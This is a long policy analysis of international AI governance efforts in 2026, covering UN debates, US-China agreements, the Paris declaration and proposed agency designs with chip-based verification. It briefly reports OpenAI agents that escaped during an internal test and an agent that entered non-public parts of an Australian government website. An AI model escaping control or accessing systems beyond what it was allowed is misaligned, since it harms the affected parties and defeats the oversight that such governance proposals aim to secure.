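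Altman argued that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also quotes him pointing to earlier times when rival countries cooperated over "a powerful new technology".

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face complicated the case for restrictions. His company had used a Chinese AI model to help fight off OpenAI's escaped agents because comparable American tools had more usage restrictions. A diplomat could conclude from his story either that AI is dangerous enough to need international control or that countries need freely available AI to defend themselves.

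Britain and France supported the companies. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the warnings "because they are right", and wanted a single set of global standards. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the world must regulate AI as it had the atom. But the first attempt to control the atom failed, and the agency that followed did not restrict the great powers' weapons.

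Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, and he urged the UN to help countries build their own expertise instead of creating a global regulatory scheme. He also said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development". His argument against an international agency doesn't depend on believing AI is safe, and more alarming evidence wouldn't necessarily refute it.

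Kratsios was right that a regulator can write bad rules for something it doesn't understand, but companies don't fully understand the systems they are building either. His argument is stronger against fixed rules than against an institution that could change its rules as it learned. When governments limited CFCs before the science was settled, they made the limits easy to revise.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also warned against forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. China therefore supported cooperation in general but did not support the Call.

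### From "hoax" to "joint guardrails"

On 14 September, a week before the Call, President Trump described fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Before meeting Xi Jinping that week, he wrote that AI would be a big topic, but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

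Five days after that meeting began, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for all AI, not only for systems that surpass people.) Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and tries to make sure they don't hack into other systems.
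2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that the accord is voluntary. It does not provide for a government auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

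That summary is fair, but the accord also shows that officials considered some risks real. They asked companies to guard against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computers on their own. The outside audits resemble part of the Call's first request. The administration had accepted that AI needed some oversight and chosen the form that burdened American companies least.

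In November Trump went a little further. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on the 18th and 19th, he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", but he mentioned "some bad elements" that needed watching. Back in Washington on the 20th, he told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super", so he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change, but reports that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

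The change is real but limited. Trump had objected to a global scheme and to rules that might slow American companies, and a bargain with one rival is consistent with the first objection and possibly the second. It is also unclear how far he now believes in a catastrophic risk. He was under pressure at home over a series of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director, and voters in both parties had shown that they disliked unlimited data centre construction. He could want guardrails for these reasons without expecting AI to threaten human survival.

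At the same press conference, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he follows through, more of the world's frontier AI will be on American soil, and an inspectorate will depend even more on American consent.

### What China wants

Xi sounded more cautious than Trump from the start. At the White House on 24 September, he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". He also proposed working together to prevent people from misusing AI, according to the Chinese account of the talks cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). China already regulates algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content.

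China is also promoting its own institution. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, and Xi recommended it to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and give poorer countries a share in AI. Such a body can be useful to its members whether or not the United States joins, but it can't restrain the leading AI powers while one of them rejects any global arrangement. American officials would also have reason to distrust an organisation that their main rival designed and would host.

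China, like almost everyone, wants humans to keep control of AI, but a country can share that goal without letting foreigners check its compliance. Nothing Fu Cong asked for at the Security Council would require inspectors. China admits international inspectors to its chemical plants but, as Wilkinson and colleagues note, it will not let outsiders examine confidential AI models.

China's enthusiasm for open-source AI creates a further problem. Publishing a model provides some transparency because anyone can then test it. But those tests don't cover models still in training, and a developer can't withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous. An institution that convened states when a model crossed a threshold would be most useful before publication. At that stage, either Chinese developers would have to let outsiders inspect their models or other states would have to take their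 word.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks on the weekend before the September summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes the new exchanges as their first AI dialogue. The new series, however, has the backing of both presidents.

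| | What officials have said | What remains unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** (September) | Each government can alert the other directly to a serious AI incident | Which incidents count, who staffs the channel, what happens after an alert |
| **Regular dialogue** (September) | Talks on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by November | A date for any separate session; an agenda that both governments have published |
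| **Military decisions** (November) | Humans must take part in major military operations | What is "major", how much human involvement is enough, how anyone would check |
| **Joint guardrails** (November) | Trump says the two presidents will have some | Everything else |

The White House announced the channel and the dialogue in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026). The two governments use different names for the talks. The White House says both leaders chose the term "super intelligence", while China's ministry calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

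The incident channel is the most concrete of the four. Like the notification convention that followed Chernobyl, it is for warning others after something has gone wrong. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Christopher LaRoche's concern, raised in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria for what to report, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The channel is supposed to prevent that kind of mistake, so agreeing on these criteria matters more than announcing the channel.

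Earlier channels have also failed when relations were bad. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but rarely used it. Their armed forces held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November 2026, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

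A channel between only the United States and China does nothing for other countries. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York on the day of the Security Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had entered non-public parts of an Australian government website in June. The channel would not have alerted him, which helps to explain why he and others asked for shared reporting in the Call.

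The military understanding is even less well documented. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the Shenzhen talks. The public learned of it from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who gave two versions in one television interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow AI to choose targets once a person had approved the operation.

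Even the stronger version might change little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. A person who approves every recommendation is still "involved". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House did include that commitment in its written account.

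The dialogue promised for November was probably the presidents' own discussion in Shenzhen. On 10 November Bessent said that their meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later neither government had announced a date for a separate session, and none seems to have taken place by early December. The presidents' discussion produced two announcements but no known exchange of testing methods between specialists.

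On 16 November, two days before the summit opened, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent said American companies must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both governments evidently think they can talk about accidents while they compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did through their hotline after 1963.

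### The Paris declaration

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, to agree on a text that companies could also sign. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral.

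Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that Bessent took part but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. It gives a slightly different list, with six countries and ten companies.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering loss of control as well as misuse. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, share information about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". A rule covering only public release would not have applied to OpenAI's agents, which escaped during an internal test.

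The declaration is weaker than the Call on institutions. It mentions the Call as one of several useful efforts but does not repeat the proposal for a new body, and its text on incident reporting goes no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards and oversee them. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. It also notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked enforcement power.

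Twenty-four countries have now signed at least one of the two texts, but only five signed both. Britain, France and Japan joined an effort that cites the Call but would not require them to consider an institution. Germany, Australia, Singapore and a dozen others backed the Call but are not on the Paris list. France got companies to sign as well as governments, which the Call had not tried to do, but gave up the institution to do so.

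### India and the G20

India is on neither list. Under its national guidelines of November 2025, innovation takes priority over caution and there is no immediate need for a separate AI law. India has also objected for decades to international bodies that let advanced countries police everyone else, as it did when it helped limit the IAEA's safeguards in 1956. It would probably want any AI agency to offer access to technology as well as inspections. The Call seems to have been written with this objection in mind, since its aim is stronger oversight "without widening the gap" between countries in access to AI.

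The next chance to bring all these governments together is the G20, whose members include the United States, China, India, Russia and the main European powers. Its leaders meet in December at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, where Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year, as CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports. Britain then takes over the presidency for 2027 and intends to make AI its central focus.

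The G20 can't make binding law, and any member can in practice block a joint statement. But it created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, and a British presidency could plausibly aim for a similar body without legal powers, perhaps like the standards body that Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed. The 2009 reform followed a financial crisis, whereas Burnham would have to persuade Trump with only a warning.

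### Which of the six conditions had changed by December

Industry's position had changed most. In September the heads of two leading companies asked the Security Council for common rules, and by November several companies had accepted outside evaluation and shutdown mechanisms. Meta did not sign in Paris, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay on 22 November warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. The companies have not yet accepted a rule that anyone could enforce against them, but a government that proposed one could no longer say the industry was united against it.

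Leaders' belief in a shared danger had changed less than the headlines suggest. Twenty governments called the risks serious, and Trump moved from "hoax" to "too super" in under ten weeks. But the condition requires leaders to think AI could ruin their own country even if that country won the race. Xi's remarks about human control are compatible with that belief but don't show that he holds it. Bessent's insistence on an American lead suggests the administration still mainly fears coming second.

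Negotiators also have more to work with than they had in the summer: a list of functions for an institution, a network of national testing institutes that the Paris signatories want to build on, and a forum in which American and Chinese officials meet. But none of the texts is a draft treaty, so if a serious accident happened in January, governments would still have to settle what an agency could inspect and who would pay for it.

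Domestic approval has hardly been discussed, because an incident channel and a presidential understanding don't need a Senate vote, though a treaty would. Trump's change of tone might make Republicans more willing to support a treaty, especially since he could present it as a deal he had struck with Xi. By contrast, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. Congress has not yet voted on allowing foreign inspectors into American data centres, so neither position has been tested.

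It is still not clear that each leading power would gain from a binding agreement. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips. A government that believes this will see a mutual limit as giving up its lead, which the chip restrictions of 16 November were meant to preserve. If China is behind, it might gain more from a limit, which gives American officials another reason to be suspicious.

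Verification had changed least. Every arrangement between Washington and Beijing relies on each government to report its own incidents and keep its word. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even those. The "joint guardrails" would be a much larger step if they included such an exchange, for example safety tests that each country could run on the other's released models and compare with the developer's results. The tests would not cover models still in training, but they would be the first check either government had allowed the other to make.

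## Designs for an AI agency and what each asks states to believe

The leaders who called for an international AI institution in September 2026 did not specify how much power it would have. Four published designs would give it very different amounts.

Trager (2026), in *Foreign Affairs*, proposes a body that writes safety standards and lists the countries that fail to meet them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which governments would pause any model that looked too dangerous. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an inspectorate and an agreement to deny advanced chips to countries that do not join the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose stopping the training of more powerful AI altogether.

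Most of their thresholds are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| | Where duties begin | Who must join | How others check | What leaders must believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standards body** | Dangers that members define | Enough trading partners to draw in the US and China | Reviews of national laws; data from computing providers | AI needs safety rules at home |
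| **Conditional treaty** | A level of computing power that government institutes set | The US and China | Audits of models and companies; oversight of chips | Some models may be too dangerous to finish |
| **Inspectorate with chip controls** | 10²⁶ FLOP | The US and the allies that make chips | Chip registry and remote checks, then inspections | Careless development abroad threatens their security |
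| **Halt** | Monitoring from 10²² FLOP, a ban above 10²⁴ | The US and China, then nearly everyone | Inspectors with continuous access to chips; checks on researchers | Superintelligence could kill everyone, whoever builds it |

### A standards body without inspectors

Trager's model is the Financial Action Task Force. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. The task force began with 16 members and now has 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards against money laundering.

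Countries whose laws or regulators fall short in its reviews go on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a black list. Members must make their banks scrutinise transactions with blacklisted countries more closely. Many banks go further and leave those countries, because a bank that mishandles a risky client may face fines of billions of dollars and lose the partners it needs to clear dollar payments. Grey-listed countries pay more for finance and attract less investment.

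Trager thinks governments could found an AI body in the same way within months. Members might agree to ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. Each government would write the standards into its own law. A reviewer could read American law to check whether the United States requires companies to report incidents, and would not need to visit the companies.

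Members could refuse AI services from countries that regulate AI badly and stop selling them what they need to build AI. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print circuits on chips, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan materials. An earlier version of the proposal, by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), also drew on the UN bodies for aviation and shipping and suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

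To join, leaders would have to want some safety rules at home and expect exclusion to be worse than compliance. They would not have to expect an AI catastrophe or trust one another. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues for a pact that does not depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

The weak point is limited leverage over the United States. Blacklisting hurts countries that need dollars, but the United States issues them. It also has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). China has 15 per cent and the European Union about 5. Taiwan and the Netherlands also depend on American military protection and would hesitate to cut off American companies.

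Trager answers that Washington and Beijing would probably join if their trading partners did. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who add that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil could make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and audits. This could work for standards that cost companies little. A company would run an extra test to keep its European customers, but it would probably not give up a lead that it or its government considered decisive. Trager does not expect a binding treaty on the pace of AI at present, and proposes the body as a foundation for stronger measures.

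### A treaty that pauses dangerous models

The conditional treaty would let AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set its threshold. The thresholds in other proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, so researchers are far from agreeing on where the danger begins.

Above the threshold, the institutes would examine each model during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management, and cloud providers would have to identify their customers. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make sure development paused. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply these rules to military models too.

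A government could sign this treaty hoping that its own companies would never have to stop. It would only need to believe that a model might fail its audit, and that stopping would then be worth the losses. The proposal concedes that even this may require a change in how the public and policymakers see the risk, and that people may respond only to harm that has already happened. It therefore recommends mandatory incident reports, which would give governments evidence before a larger disaster.

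The treaty's main problem is that its decisions rest on immature tests. Britain's institute says that evaluations cannot yet certify a model as safe, and rewording a prompt can change the result. Security rules may also let only the home country's institute examine a model fully, so Chinese officials would have to accept an American verdict on American AI.

Scholefield and colleagues reply that institutes could require a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risks are below a set limit, and that an international body could conduct inspections to reduce suspicion. But much of the evidence in a safety case would still come from the same tests. The treaty looks more workable for dangers that testers can probe directly, such as skill at cyberattacks, than for loss of control.

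*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recommends starting with restraints that require less trust than a pause does. One is a protocol for responding to alarms from automated systems. Each side would follow it out of self-interest, and it could prevent an accidental war, but it would leave companies free to train any model they liked.

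### An inspectorate backed by chip controls

Belfield's agency would harmonise its members' domestic rules, check that members follow them and, like the IAEA, help to spread the technology's benefits. To monitor compliance, staff would first compare companies' published safety policies with the findings of outside testers, then try remote checks on chips, and only later send auditors into data centres.

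A "Secure Chips Agreement" would give countries a reason to comply with the agency's safeguards. Members would not sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed to meet them, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports. Few countries would have to agree, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate production. The agreement would affect only about one chip in 400,000.

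Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. It would have more power than the conditional treaty's institutes, but leaders would have to believe less to create it, only that careless or hostile development abroad threatens them. Most of the founders would mainly be restraining other countries. The superpowers supported nuclear inspectors in the 1960s for much the same reason.

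An agency without China would leave the second AI power unrestrained and encourage it to make its own chips. Belfield replies that American export controls already have these effects, and the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. That is true, but Washington was still tightening its controls in November 2026, so Beijing would have reason to doubt the offer. The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind, either. Lee's *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI* cites a Stanford index in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026.

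### A halt to more powerful AI

Scher and colleagues would limit the training of any new model to about one-twentieth of the computing power used for GPT-4. They would also limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them two years at full speed and four at half speed. But they could finish a run of 10²³ FLOP in five months even at half speed. A small hidden cluster could therefore complete runs ten times the size at which monitoring is supposed to begin.

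Limits on computing power also weaken as methods improve. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP could match a current run of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

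The United States and China would at first be the only members of a governing council, which would decide by consensus, and either could veto the technical staff's recommendations. Because the council also approves challenge inspections, the draft seems to let either country block an inspection on its own territory, as a permanent member of the Security Council can block an investigation of biological weapons. Each could still rely on its own intelligence services and on the inspectors' routine access to declared chips.

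Leaders would have to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone even if their own country built it, that nobody will soon know how to control it, and that safety is worth halting development for perhaps decades. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* adds that such systems would pursue their own objectives, so no state could use them as weapons. Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough. They also hope to win over people who mainly fear war or mass unemployment, though these people might want to end the halt much sooner.

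Banned research would be harder to find than a large data centre. Scher and colleagues say that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also look for unapproved methods in the smaller training runs that the agreement permits. These checks might work for a few years, but over decades more people would acquire the skills, and AI systems might be able to do the research themselves.

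### How states could check compliance

The body Trager proposes could rely mostly on laws and company data. The other designs depend on knowing where advanced chips are and what they are used for.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Customs and financial records** | Who buys chips in bulk | Usable now |
| **Satellites, infrared images, electricity use** | Where large data centres are | Usable now |
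| **Chip registry** | Who holds each advanced chip | Needs reporting rules more than new science |
| **Site inspections** | Whether chips match the records and are intact | Possible once states agree on access |
| **Features built into chips** | Where a chip is and how its owner uses it | Needs research, then new or modified chips |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Secret projects and banned research | Possible now where people can speak safely |

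The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that nobody could verify an agreement with China, because AI gives off no gas that a satellite could detect. Large data centres do give off heat, though, and use a great deal of electricity. Belfield estimates that the biggest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. But satellites cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors also need some kind of access to the chips.

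A registry of new chips could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Existing chips are harder to track, but Scher and colleagues argue that states must find them too, because a small share of the world's total could be enough for a secret project. Police and intelligence agencies would have to search sales records and follow up tips.

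Chips could also help inspectors verify where the hardware is. An inspector sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so every extra 1,000 kilometres adds at least 6.7 milliseconds to the round trip. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive early, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

An auditor can use a similar message to test how an owner is using chips, without seeing the data. If randomly chosen chips do not respond in time, they may be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors could also examine only a sample of chips in person. If an operator had tampered with 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre, checking 300 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Such methods would ease the trade-off between transparency and security, but they are at an early stage. Scher and colleagues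 expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first, which is what governments would find hardest to accept.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates some verification methods as moderately feasible. The technology these methods still need might take only about a year to develop, given exceptional political will. Manufacturers would then have to build any new features into their chips. Frontier companies replace their chips every few years, so the new ones could spread fairly quickly, although older chips would remain in use elsewhere. Negotiations over access may take longer than the engineering. The IAEA did not have a model agreement for inspecting whole countries until 1971, 14 years after it opened.

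Whistleblowers can reveal what chip monitoring would miss, but they would probably expose the United States more than China. A Chinese researcher who resigned and published an accusation would risk much more than an American who did the same, so Washington would be unlikely to rely on whistleblowers.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes at sites others could identify, whereas private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure. Wagman argues in Fortune (2026) that this makes finance a better model than arms control. Private ownership complicates inspection but does not rule it out, since international inspectors already visit private chemical plants. Belfield also expects only five to ten very large companies to be able to afford frontier training.

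A more serious difference is that civilian and weapons uses are harder to tell apart in AI. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is to distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material. AI chips have no comparable property to measure, since the same chip can help design a medicine or a weapon. Tight limits on AI would therefore affect far more of the economy than nuclear safeguards do.

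Software is also easy to copy, so a thief who steals one trained model can run it wherever there are enough chips. Belfield replies that training is still a large physical process, comparable to enriching uranium, and that an agency should control it before the model exists. Controlling training would not help if somebody stole a finished model, and in 2024 no AI company had security likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees.

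The military value of AI has no obvious ceiling. Once two countries can destroy each other, extra nuclear warheads add little, so they can accept limits on numbers without feeling defenceless. But nobody knows how much AI would be enough, and a government may fear that even a small secret lead could keep growing. Belief in catastrophic risk could create a ceiling, because a leader who thinks nobody could control a model beyond a certain ability has no military reason to want one.

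The supply chain makes AI easier to control than nuclear technology. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the international list of nuclear exports, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced AI chips. Chips also become outdated within years, so a country cannot stockpile them for long. But while a bomb still takes about as much plutonium as it did decades ago, the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, so chip controls would probably work best in their first few years.

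The IAEA's founders disagreed about a great deal in 1957, and managed to create the agency because membership required so little. Critics of the comparison therefore overstate how much governments agreed about the nuclear danger when they contrast it with today's disagreement about AI. Belfield hopes that tests of new models will produce agreement about AI, which is more plausible for cyberattacks than for a loss of control that nobody has yet seen.

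### When the limits would end

Most proposals to limit AI treat the limits as temporary, but few explain how governments would know when to lift them. Finke examined nine international agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the main treaties on ozone and climate, and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole agreement. Their terms for ending obligations mostly cover how a single country can leave.

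A credible end to an agreement can make joining easier because it limits what a government stands to lose. As an invented example, suppose a government values each year of shared restraint at 3 while nobody knows how to control advanced AI, and expects to lose 4 in benefits for each year that restraint continues after the problem is solved. It thinks solving the problem will take five years. A limit that ends on time is worth 15. If an open-ended limit has an even chance of lasting ten years too long, its expected value is 15 − 20, or −5, and the government will refuse to sign. A government could therefore take the danger seriously and still reject an agreement it could not get out of.

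Finke grades possible exit conditions by how well they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it does not indicate whether AI is safe. Progress in safety research tracks the danger better but is harder to verify, and experts disagree about what would count. Governments that believed more strongly in the risk would care less about sovereignty and precedent, so they could accept stricter terms.

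The paper recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice. That is as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, and it would give members time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

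The AI Futures Project, a research group, prefers a much later date. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scher and colleagues would instead wait for specific results, including strong controls on misuse and a field of safety research with years of proven success.

If the end date is known, companies could spend the last year preparing to race, and cheating becomes more tempting when little cooperation remains to lose. The rule for handling disagreement among members matters even more. Under Finke's terms the agreement would eventually lapse, so a government that never took the risk seriously could wait it out. Scher and colleagues' consensus rule would probably let a country that had fallen behind keep the limits in place long after the danger had passed.

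### The fear of concentrated power

An agency strong enough to stop dangerous AI could also concentrate power dangerously. The halt would require governments to gather chips into central sites, monitor training and track researchers, and an authoritarian government could misuse all of these measures. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their argument will persuade only those who already expect superintelligence soon, since anyone who doubts that it is coming will see new surveillance and no benefit.

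Some designs would deliberately concentrate power by allowing only one international laboratory to build the most advanced AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out that a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, though it might reduce national sovereignty. The planners of the Atomic Development Authority reasoned similarly in 1946. But Finke notes that such a laboratory could become powerful compared with a single member state, which gives governments a reason not to create it. Scholefield and colleagues would make an international laboratory follow the same rules as everyone else.

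A domestic AI agency may fall under political control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recommends independent standards and audits rather than a regulator that answers to the White House. The Dossier predicts that an international committee would consist largely of people who already support slowing AI down. Trager's design reduces both problems by leaving enforcement to many national regulators, but it could do less to stop a dangerous project.

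Countries and companies that are behind have a different worry. Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, warns that rules imposed before latecomers catch up favour the leaders. Under the halt, companies could keep using models they had already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but a newcomer could not legally train an equivalent. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that African countries mostly use AI that others build, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs.

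Negotiators could offer latecomers access to existing models and computing power, seats on the agency's board, and rules that bind its founders too. That access would have to be more dependable than the nuclear supplies that were meant to come through the IAEA.
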